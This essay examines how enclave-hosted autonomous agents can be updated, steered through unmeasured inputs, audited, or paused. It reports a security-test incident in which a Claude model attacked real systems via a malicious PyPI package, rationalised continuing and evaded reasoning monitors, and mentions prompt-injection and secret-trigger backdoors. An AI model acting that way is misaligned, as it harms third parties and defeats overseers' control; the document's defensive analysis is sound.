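Under the strictest form of consent, the agent cannot be updated at all. Version 1 remains an immutable image and keeps its keys permanently. The developer releases version 2 as a separate agent with a new wallet and new accounts, and everyone who dealt with version 1 decides whether to also deal with version 2. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $10,000 with version 1, and 60 of them move their money to version 2. Version 2 then manages $600,000, and version 1 still manages $400,000 under the rules its depositors accepted.

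EigenCloud defines an agent's identity as "code + data + upgrades + state", so an agent stays the same if it changes only by its declared process. Under that definition, a successor with new keys is a different agent and has to earn its own trust. Its predecessor could sign a recommendation for it, but nobody would have to follow it.

This arrangement protects people with long agreements better than most timelocks do. Version 1 repays its own 30-day loans, so the developer doesn't have to delay version 2 until those loans end. But the operator has to keep version 1 running, and could turn it off to make everyone switch, so the deposits should again be in a separate smart contract.

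This independence makes each release harder for the developer. Version 2 starts without version 1's followers, payment history or account permissions on other services. Businesses that connected to version 1 have to pay to connect to version 2. A developer can't ask people to move every week for a bug fix, so successors suit agents that change perhaps once a year. If version 1 has a serious flaw, everyone who hasn't moved remains exposed to it, and the developer can only urge them to leave.

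## Changing an agent without a declared code update

Signers, timelocks, votes and vetoes control which code can get an agent's keys. But an agent's behavior also depends on its settings, prompt, memory and model, and somebody may be able to change these without changing the measurement. For example, a program that follows the instructions on a web page keeps the same measurement when the page changes. According to Phala's upgrade guide, a change needs no approval if it leaves the program images and configuration the same. The guide describes such changes as rare, but they could happen every day for an agent that takes instructions from outside the enclave.

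### Environment variables

An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts, such as the password for an outside service. On dstack, the measured configuration file lists the names of the variables a program accepts, but not their values.

zkSecurity found that the machine's owner could replace these values. The developer encrypts them so that only the enclave can read them, but anyone with access to the host can get the public key needed to encrypt different ones. The encryption keeps the real values secret without proving who wrote them. An agent with replaced values still produces a valid quote with the same measurement.

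The effect of changing an environment variable depends on what the variable does. A wrong password for a data feed might only stop the agent from working. If a variable contains the address of the model's server, whoever sets it can send the agent's questions to their own server and write the answers. An operator can do this without exploiting a security flaw. Phala's *Environment Variables* explains how to give a deployed program a new set of values, which takes effect when the program restarts.

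Environment variables can also bring in new code. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the enclaves in which WhatsApp runs AI features such as message summaries. The system loaded environment variables after the processor had taken the measurement, so an insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used one called LD_PRELOAD to load malicious code without invalidating the attestation. Trail of Bits found the flaw before the service launched, and Meta fixed it by restricting the characters that values can contain and checking for dangerous variables.

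dstack's list of permitted names blocks LD_PRELOAD unless the developer includes it. An outsider can therefore read the list and look up in the source code what each variable does, but can't see the values.

The signed attestation from Google Cloud's enclave service lists the environment variables passed to the program, with their values, and any changes to its startup command, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* shows that a verifier can reject an agent whose startup command has been changed. Listing values works well for settings such as a server's address, but it would expose a password. A program could instead publish a hash of a long random password, so that outsiders could at least see when the password changed.

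### Prompts and settings fetched after launch

A developer who wants to adjust an agent without restarting it can have it download its prompt from a server. The measurement covers the code that downloads the prompt, but not the prompt itself. An outsider who visits the same address may not get the same text as the agent, because the server can respond differently to different visitors.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used a similar arrangement for agents that mostly ran on their owners' computers. To join, an agent installed a file of instructions, one of which was to fetch a page from Moltbook's website about every four hours and follow it. The programmer Simon Willison warned that the site's owner could abuse this or that someone could hack the site. Running the agents in enclaves would not have removed that risk.

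The prompt can also come from the host machine. dstack lets the host pass an optional settings file to the program, and zkSecurity found that the measurement did not cover this file. If an agent read its prompt from the file, the machine's owner could rewrite the prompt without changing the measurement.

WhatsApp's enclaves load a prompt only if Cloudflare, an outside company, has recorded the prompt's hash in a log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the attestation includes proof of this record. Meta keeps the prompts themselves private, so outsiders can see that a prompt has changed but not how. Meta also decides which prompts to submit, so it still controls the changes that the log makes visible.

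An agent on dstack could keep a similar record without a log company. Programs there can add entries to the RTMR3 register while they run, so the agent could add the hash of each prompt before using it. If anyone later removed an entry from the list, the list would no longer match the register. But the agent already has its keys by the time it adds a hash, so this would reveal a bad prompt without blocking it.

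### Movable tags and plugins

Somebody can replace a program image without changing the measured configuration file if the file identifies the image by a tag, a movable label such as "latest". The new program gets the agent's keys, so this is a complete code update. It can also happen without bad intent, because tags move to new images as patches come out, as Docker notes.

An outsider can find tags by reading the configuration file, but can't tell from the measurement which image a tag delivered. Included files can create the same problem. Docker's *Trust model for Compose files* warns that a configuration file can include others from remote sources, which can change independently of the file the reader inspected.

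Plugins, which add tools or instructions to a running agent, raise a similar problem. The measurement covers the code that loads plugins but not a plugin downloaded later. If the plugin contains code, it may be able to read the agent's keys. A plugin that contains only text can also give someone lasting influence over the agent, as Moltbook's instruction file did.

A safe loader accepts a plugin only if its hash is in the measured image or has gone through the approval process. Meta's enclaves check additional software packages against a list of expected hashes and the public log before loading them. An outsider can read an agent's source code to find out whether its loader does something similar.

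### Memory and remote models

An agent's memory has to change as the agent works, so a fixed measurement can cover the rules for who may write to the memory but not its contents. Nous Research's *Setting your pet rock free*, written by the builders of TEE_HEE, argues that an agent's memory, control loop and model can be public but must be tamper-proof, while its accounts also need secrecy. The builders kept TEE_HEE's memory in the enclave.

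If an agent instead keeps its memory in a database and the developer has the password, the developer could add a false note saying that depositors agreed last week to move their money to a certain address. The model could not tell this note from a genuine memory. To prevent this, the program can sign each note with a key that only the enclave has and ignore notes without a valid signature. An outsider can check the source code to see whether the program does this.

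Signatures don't help against text that the agent stores itself. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that individually harmless-looking fragments can enter an agent's long-term memory and later combine into instructions. Outsiders might notice these instructions only when the agent acts on them, unless the agent publishes its memory.

A remote model is also outside the measurement, which covers at most the model's name and its provider's address. The provider can replace the model and keep the name. If the provider has no ties to the operator, the operator still can't alter the agent, but the provider can alter it alone.

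An outsider could send the provider the same test questions every day and look for changes in the answers. This might reveal a new model, but answers can vary even when the model stays the same, and a provider that recognized the agent's account could treat the agent's questions differently from the outsider's. The provider could give better evidence by running the model in an enclave and including the model's hash in the attestation, as Meta does for WhatsApp.

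### The dstack audit

Between 26 May and 13 June 2025, two consultants from zkSecurity reviewed dstack's attestation libraries, the software that sets up each enclave and the files used to build the operating system. They did not fully review the key management service and recommended a separate audit of it.

They reported 14 findings, of which one was high severity, seven medium, four low and two informational. (Phala's *dstack Security Audit* counts 12.) The high-severity finding was that dstack built its virtual firmware in a configuration that trusted the host's software, and Phala switched to a configuration that doesn't. Five of the other findings concern ways to change a program without declaring the change.

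| Finding | Severity | Phala's response |
|---|---|---|
| The host could replace environment values | Medium | Expanded the documentation and planned a way to authenticate the values |
| The default test key service released keys whatever the new code's hash | Medium | Expanded the documentation |
| Configuration files could name images by movable tags | Medium | Agreed to document hashes as mandatory in production |
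| The measurement left out two settings files | Low | Explained in the documentation why measuring them was unnecessary |
| Users had too little guidance on assessing programs, including suspicious variable names | Informational | Added documentation |

Unlike in the other four cases, the new code in the test key service case has a different measurement. An outsider could notice this, but the service ignored it. zkSecurity worried that people who followed the default setup instructions would be exposed to this problem, and recommended that the default include a rule for updates.

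Phala fixed several of the audit's other findings in code, but it answered these five mainly with documentation. This is partly reasonable, because a general framework can't know which settings would let someone steer a particular program. But each developer then has to secure those settings, and the documentation is inconsistent. A later Phala page describes image hashes as "recommended", and an example in its guide to environment variables uses the tag "latest" rather than a hash.

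The severity ratings also apply to dstack in general. The unmeasured settings file is a minor problem for a program that never reads it, but a serious one for an agent that takes its prompt from that file.

Phala's *Complete Chain of Trust* gives verifiers a 21-item checklist and a proof that any program passing it has "no security gaps". The proof assumes that an attacker must change the hardware, firmware, operating system, application, keys or certificates. Someone can change an environment value, a downloaded prompt, a memory or a remote model without changing any of these. Passing the checklist is good evidence of which code an agent is running, but its operator could still steer it.

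### Steering or ordinary influence

Everything an agent reads can affect what it does. If every input counted as an update path, only an agent that ignored the world could be independent. A useful test for a hidden update path is therefore:

*Can someone choose an input that the fixed code treats as an instruction and that no approval process covers?*

An instruction here means an input that the code lets someone use to direct how the agent treats other people or their property. The agent's prompt counts as an instruction because whoever writes it can affect every customer. A customer's request to withdraw $100 does not, since the code limits it to that customer's own deposit.

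Information can also work as an instruction. If the code buys an asset whenever a particular website lists a low price, whoever runs the website can make the agent buy by listing a false low price. A price set by many traders on an open market is an ordinary influence rather than an instruction, because no one person can choose it, though a rich trader may be able to move it for a while.

An approval process makes the path a declared one, which outsiders can assess by asking who must agree and how much notice they get.

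Someone who can change an agent's prompt but not its code doesn't have update control in the strict sense and can use only the tools that the existing code provides. If a fixed outer program limits spending to 1% a day, the limit applies whoever writes the prompt. But if the agent's tools can send any amount to any address, whoever writes the prompt can take all the agent's funds, just as someone who installed new code could.

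Language models complicate the test because they sometimes follow instructions in text that the code gave them only as information. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* reports that content on Moltbook triggered more than 1,000 agents in under a week. This is a security flaw rather than a hidden update path, since the code gives the people who post there no authority over the agents. If the developer had trained the model to obey a secret phrase, however, that phrase would in practice be a hidden update path. Reading the code would not reveal it, so an agent can appear to pass the test even though someone who knows the phrase can control it.

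### A fixed image with a daily prompt

Suppose an agent manages $500,000 in deposits and runs from an immutable image, but downloads its prompt from the developer's website every midnight. The developer truthfully tells depositors that nobody can change the code, but can still change the agent's instructions by editing the prompt.

The prompt gives the developer a hidden way to update the agent. The developer chooses it, nobody has to approve it, and the code treats it as standing instructions for everyone's money. The developer could use it to make the agent invest cautiously on Tuesday, put everything into a token the developer owns on Wednesday, and invest cautiously again on Thursday. The measurement would be the same on all three days. The company that hosts the website, or anyone who hacked the website, could also change the prompt.

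The immutable image makes this harder to fix, because nobody can remove the download. If the developer loses the website's domain name, a stranger could buy it and write the agent's prompt.

The developer could have designed the agent differently before launch.

| Design | What the test shows |
|---|---|
| The prompt is part of the measured image | No update path through the prompt |
| The agent accepts any prompt that the developer has signed | A hidden update path, closed to hackers without the signing key but open to the developer |
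| The agent publishes each prompt as it starts using it | A hidden update path that leaves a record but gives no warning |
| The agent accepts only prompts whose hashes have waited seven days in a timelock | A declared update path with a week's notice, if the developer also publishes the text |

With the timelock, the developer could accurately claim that nobody can change the code, and that nobody can change the prompt without seven days' notice.

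### Checks for a verifier

A verifier can look for undeclared changes in the following order. The early checks establish which program to examine, so if they fail, the later checks are of little use.

1. Request a fresh quote that includes a random number of your own. Check the hardware's signature, and confirm that debug mode is off and that the operating system is a production image. dstack's development image includes tools for logging in remotely.
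2. Rebuild the program from its source code and compare the measurements.
3. Find out which key management service the agent uses, which dstack records in RTMR3. Confirm that the service refuses unapproved measurements, and identify who controls its approved-code list, its own code and the list of permitted operating systems.
4. Check that the configuration identifies every image by its hash. Do the same for any configuration files that it includes.
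5. List the environment variables that the program accepts and find out what each one does. Unless the attestation reveals its value, treat a variable as an update path if it can load code, allow someone to log in or redirect the agent to another model.
6. Search the source code for everything else the program reads after launch, including settings files, web pages, plugins and memory. Find out who can write to each, and apply the test for a hidden update path.
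7. Find out where the model runs, who can replace it and whether the attestation would show the change.
8. For every path, declared or hidden, work out the smallest group that could use it and how much notice outsiders would get. Reject any claim of independence that is stronger than the easiest path allows.
9. Request new quotes regularly, and repeat the other checks whenever the approved-code list changes or the agent starts using a different outside service.

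## What an agent loses when it cannot be updated

A developer who wants to give a verifier no grounds for objection can launch an immutable image that takes no outside instructions. Nobody could then update the agent, whether to steer it or to repair it. Its bugs and any harmful tendencies in its model would remain. The model would fall behind newer ones, and the services the agent uses would change while its code stayed the same. A developer has to weigh these losses against the independence gained by freezing the code.

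### Bugs that nobody can fix

An update can't bring back stolen money. Algithami notes that a mistake in an ordinary request, such as one to a weather service, produces wrong information, while a mistake in a blockchain payment can lose money permanently. A compromised agent could also empty its wallet before anyone could step in. Updates therefore help mainly when somebody honest finds the bug first, or when the first theft doesn't take everything.

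Honest people sometimes find vulnerabilities before attackers do. The developers of Shade Agents had a new version ready when they disclosed the old one's vulnerabilities, but an immutable agent built on the old version would still have them.

An agent that cannot be updated is also harder to defend against attackers. If its code and model are public so that outsiders can check them, anyone can run a private copy and try as many messages as it takes to get the model to send money. The same message will probably work on the real agent. A developer who can update the agent can block that message after its first use, but a frozen agent may send money every time it receives the message.

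### Misbehavior found after release

A language model can have harmful tendencies that its makers miss. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database.

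Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which it found only in August. At first, in July, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with altered evidence, and the model kept attacking until the evidence showed unambiguously that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

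If a developer had built an immutable agent around a model with the same tendencies, these discoveries would have helped its users only as a reason to stop using it. Updating the agent would have partly helped. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

These figures come from tests that told the models to carry out cyberattacks, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. The developer of a trading agent can't be sure at launch whether it will ever face a comparable situation. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, and it says other gaps in its tests probably remain.

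### A model that stays the same

The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, from GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Suppose that in July 2024 a developer had built an agent on Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which anyone can download, and made it impossible to update. That model scores 129. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026, so the agent would have fallen 33 points behind in under two years.

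How much an agent loses when it cannot be updated depends on its job. A model that could sort invoices in 2024 can still sort them, but a model that trades or negotiates has to deal with newer models on the other side, and one that reads messages from strangers has to resist newer models' attempts to persuade it. A developer can avoid much of this loss by putting a replaceable model inside a fixed program, but then somebody gets to choose the model.

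Newer models also make the agent's old bugs more dangerous, because attackers can use those models to search the frozen code. Even if a developer has the best available models check the code before launch, attackers can use every model released afterwards. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed, the models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run with no person directing each step.

### Surroundings that change

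An agent's code contains assumptions about the services it uses. Qu and colleagues think an agent that supports itself indefinitely would need to rewrite its own code, because they expect platforms to change their policies and interfaces and profitable opportunities to disappear. They also observe that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on a single source of income, typically issuing a novelty token, and that a change in a platform's policy could end that income. If an agent rents its model, the provider can also stop it at once by banning its account or retiring the interface.

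TEE_HEE shows how specific these assumptions can be. According to Nous Research, the program used a web browser to change the account's passwords, then obtained an access token from Twitter and used it to post every 30 minutes. If Twitter had canceled the token months later, the program would have had to log in again through the website, whose pages might no longer have matched its script. This risk was small for TEE_HEE, which handed over its account after a week, but it would matter for an agent meant to run for years.

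Changes like these usually stop an agent, as hardware failures do, rather than making it act against its depositors' interests. But if a price feed switches from dollars to cents, an agent that cannot be updated might value everything at a hundred times its real price and trade accordingly. An agent that uses only a few unchangeable smart contracts is less exposed to such changes than one that depends on a dozen websites.

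### When updating beats freezing

A simple model can compare the danger from bugs with the danger from updates. It needs four numbers:

- **b** is the chance in a given year of a ruinous bug, which would cost depositors everything if nobody could fix it.
- **p** is the share of that loss that an update prevents.
- **a** is the chance in a given year that somebody abuses or steals the power to update and tries to take everything.
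- **e** is the share of the agent's value that depositors withdraw before the hostile version takes effect.

The expected yearly loss is

frozen agent: b

updatable agent: b × (1 − p) + a × (1 − e)

Updating therefore beats freezing when

b × p > a × (1 − e)

Suppose b is 10%, p is 80% and a is 3%, and updates take effect at once, so e is 0. In an average year, a frozen agent loses 10% of its value, while an updatable one loses 5% (2% to bugs and 3% to abuse). Freezing is better only if a is above 8%.

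A delay raises e, because depositors have time to leave, but it lowers p, because attackers have longer to exploit a bug before the fix arrives. The table uses assumed values of p = 60% and e = 70% for a 7-day delay, and p = 30% and e = 90% for a 30-day delay, with b still at 10%.

| Yearly chance of abuse (a) | Loss with no delay | Loss with a 7-day delay | Loss with a 30-day delay | Loss if frozen |
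|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 10% |
| 3% | 5.0% | 4.9% | 7.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10% |
| 30% | 32.0% | 13.0% | 10.0% | 10% |

With a trustworthy update authority, delaying updates does more harm than good. When *a* is 3%, a 7-day delay makes almost no difference, because it lowers the harm from abuse by 2.1 points and raises the harm from unfixed bugs by 2 points. When *a* is 10%, instant updates are worse than freezing the code, but updates with a 7-day delay are better than either. Freezing becomes better than a 7-day delay when *a* exceeds 20%, and better than a 30-day delay when *a* exceeds 30%.

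The result also reverses if the code is very good. Suppose the developer has tested and proved a small program so thoroughly that b is only 1%, while a is still 3%. Freezing and a 30-day delay then tie at a risk of 1% a year, compared with 1.3% for a 7-day delay and 3.2% for instant updates. This supports freezing the small program that guards an agent's money, even when the developer can still change the rest.

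All these numbers are invented, because nobody has measured them for agents. The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer.

Updates can introduce bugs as well as fix them. A developer who had rebuilt an agent with Mythos 5's malicious package would have let the attack in, while an image frozen the week before would have been safe from it. But the model counts only sudden ruin. It makes freezing look better than it is by leaving out the slower losses that come as the agent's AI model ages and its surroundings change.

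Depositors can also leave a frozen agent if they hear about a bug in time, which would bring its loss below b. Both a and b also change over time. Abuse becomes more tempting as deposits grow. Bugs may become easier to exploit as attackers' tools improve, or rarer in code that has survived years of attack.

Finally, the only benefit of independence that the model includes is preventing theft. But a business may also refuse to connect to an updatable agent because it fears the developer's future demands, as in Grossman and Hart's theory. The model also counts only depositors' money, so it leaves out any harm the agent does to other people.

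### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied a similar choice between restricting people's future options and letting them respond to new information. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but will later learn more about how much they need. Removing every future choice would prevent the overspending, but the person couldn't act on what they learned. The paper examines which choices the person should leave open.

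One of its applications is a constitution for a government that values public spending more than its citizens do. Suppose an agent's developer takes the government's place, and each year learns what share of the agent's funds is worth spending on repairs. Any share from 0% to 10% is equally likely, and nobody else can observe it. The developer is paid for the repairs and always wants to spend 25% more on them than is worth spending.

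Under simple assumptions about payoffs, the best rule lets the developer spend any amount up to a cap of about 8.3%. The developer reaches the cap whenever the true figure is above 6.7%. In those years the true figure averages (6.7% + 10%)/2, or 8.3%, so the cap is right on average. In other years the developer overspends somewhat, which is the drawback of letting them act on what they know. If the developer wanted to spend twice the true figure, the best cap would fall to 6.7%, so the developer should have less freedom when the conflict of interest is greater.

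For agents, the theory suggests that depositors do better by allowing some changes than by allowing none or all. A daily spending limit around a replaceable model works like the cap. But the theory fits budgets better than code. Depositors can limit spending by shrinking the budget, but they can't limit an update simply by allowing less of it, because a single line of code can give away a wallet.

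The conflict between commitment and flexibility also depends on the news being private. Amador and colleagues point out that if an outsider could verify the need, a contract could depend on it, with no loss of commitment or flexibility. L2BEAT's Stage 2 applies this reasoning to bugs that a program can detect, but few of an agent's bugs can be detected that way.

In *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original paper's results and showed that the best rule can sometimes include "money burning", which adds pure waste to some choices so that people make them only when they have good reason. An update delay is partly like this, because it imposes a loss on every update, including the honest ones. Halac and Yared extend the theory to needs that persist over time, as an unfixed bug does. They also note that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a response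 to every event, which is also true of an agent's code.

### Agents that nobody can correct

The safety objection to an agent that nobody can fix is mostly about people other than its depositors. Depositors can decide for themselves whether to accept such an agent, but other people may have no choice.

Qu and colleagues worry about agents that fund themselves and adapt to whatever makes money. If spam or fraud brings in more than honest work, such an agent may drift toward it, even if its developer meant no harm. Ordinary malware typically stays as its author wrote it, but this agent could keep improving its methods and hire people for tasks in the physical world. Qu and colleagues think training models to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce the risk considerably but can't rule out such drift over a long deployment.

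The agents in that argument can rewrite their own code, but an agent running from an immutable image can't. Freezing the code removes one source of drift, but the agent's memory still grows and the world it reads about still changes. According to Hu and Fangting, when an agent's owner dies or disappears, its drift goes unnoticed and accumulates because nobody monitors or corrects it. They cite Spore.fun, where agents' views diverged just from exposure to social media. The developer of an immutable agent may monitor it and notice the drift, but can't correct it.

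Hu and colleagues found the same worry among people who build these agents when they conducted 13 interviews and analyzed ten recorded talks. The central dilemma they found is that people put agents in enclaves because they distrust human operators, but language models are unreliable too, and the protection that keeps operators out also prevents anyone from stepping in. On one interviewee's app, agents wrote posts that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete the posts. Another interviewee compared the risk to putting nuclear codes in a vulnerable database. Most participants were developers or industry pioneers, many recruited through personal referrals, so the study is better evidence of what builders fear than of how often agents go wrong.

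It is also harder to hold anyone responsible for an agent that has no controller. One interviewee thought their team remained legally liable for an agent because the team controlled whether it kept running. If a team gives up that control, people harmed by the agent may have nobody to sue. Qu and colleagues suggest making it possible to freeze or seize an agent's funds. They would also hold liable anyone who materially helps deploy an agent or benefits from its deployment, especially if required safeguards are missing.

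Defenders of independent agents reply that users need protection from operators. An operator who can correct a misbehaving agent can also make a well-behaved one steal. Nous Research calls an agent that can't prove it has sole ownership of its accounts "just a sophisticated puppet". One interviewee said that people trust an agent with tokens because no human holds keys that would let them suddenly sell everything. Another asked how else depositors could know that nobody had put in a back door.

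This reply is convincing about operators, some of whom have impersonated their own agents for money, but less so when it treats machines as more honest than people. An interviewee told Hu and colleagues that AIs won't trick people the way humans do. But when Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its break-in, the model admitted possible harm more readily after being told that no outside observer would see its answers.

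The reply also offers little to outsiders whom the agent harms, since they have no deposit for an operator to steal. They need someone who can stop a harmful agent. This conflicts less than it seems to with the interests of depositors, who need a sound agent to be safe from redirection. Both groups can get what they need if one person can pause the agent but nobody can rewrite it.

### A role that can only pause

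Suppose a smart contract holds the agent's money, and a guardian can make the contract block the agent's payments temporarily. The guardian can't approve code, write the agent's prompt or choose who gets paid.

Someone can already stop most agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes intelligence autonomy, which AI researchers usually mean, from execution autonomy, which blockchains offer. Owning a wallet gives an agent neither, because its operator may still be able to shut down the model or the machine. Hu and Fangting point out that companies that issue digital dollars can freeze an agent's balance, and that websites can refuse to list the agent. A guardian leaves these powers in place and adds a way for someone unconnected to the operator to stop the agent under published rules.

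A pause in the contract is also more reliable than switching off a server. An interviewee told Hu and colleagues that it is very hard to prove an agent has shut down and won't start again elsewhere. If the contract rejects the agent's signature, no copy of the agent can move the money, however many are running. But the contract controls only the money, so it can't stop the agent from posting on social media unless the agent's account has a similar control.

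A pause is most useful together with a delay on updates, because it can protect the money while a fix waits out the delay. In the earlier example with a 7-day delay and a = 3%, if a guardian raises p from 60% to 75%, the expected loss falls from 4.9% to 3.4%. But if the pause also blocks withdrawals, depositors can't escape a hostile update, so e drops to 0 and the loss rises to 5.5%, which is worse than having no delay at all. Withdrawals should therefore continue during a pause. If the bug is in the withdrawal function, the contract may have to stop withdrawals, and should then postpone any pending update by the same amount of time.

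The guardian has to notice the problem before a pause can help. A monitoring program could do this, and the operator could even be allowed to improve it, since a program that can only pause the agent gives its author no way to direct the agent. In Anthropic's tests, its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. These results suggest that a guardian should judge an agent by what it does to real accounts and not rely on its explanations.

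A guardian can still do a lot of damage without ever choosing the agent's actions.

| How a guardian could abuse the role | A rule that would limit the abuse |
|---|---|
| Pause the agent just before a loan is due, so that it loses its collateral | Let repayments of existing debts through during a pause |
| Keep renewing the pause until depositors or the developer pay | End each pause after a few days and require a wider group to extend it |
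| Pause the agent to stop it from voting or bidding against a friend | Publish a reason for each pause and let depositors replace the guardian |
| Bet that the agent's token will fall, then pause the agent | Require the guardian to post a deposit that a court or arbitrator can award to victims |
| Ignore a dangerous bug in return for a bribe | Let any one of several independent guardians start a short pause |

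Some of these rules conflict. Several guardians are harder to bribe into inaction than one, but they also give a thief more keys to steal and a blackmailer more people to pressure. Allowing debt repayments during a pause protects lenders, but a hostile program could invent a debt to its own developer. The exception therefore has to cover only debts that the contract recorded before the pause.

If the agent is immutable, nobody can fix it during a pause, so the same bug or the same model is still there when the pause ends. The pause can still give depositors time to withdraw. If the danger is permanent, the contract should return the remaining deposits and never let the agent spend again.
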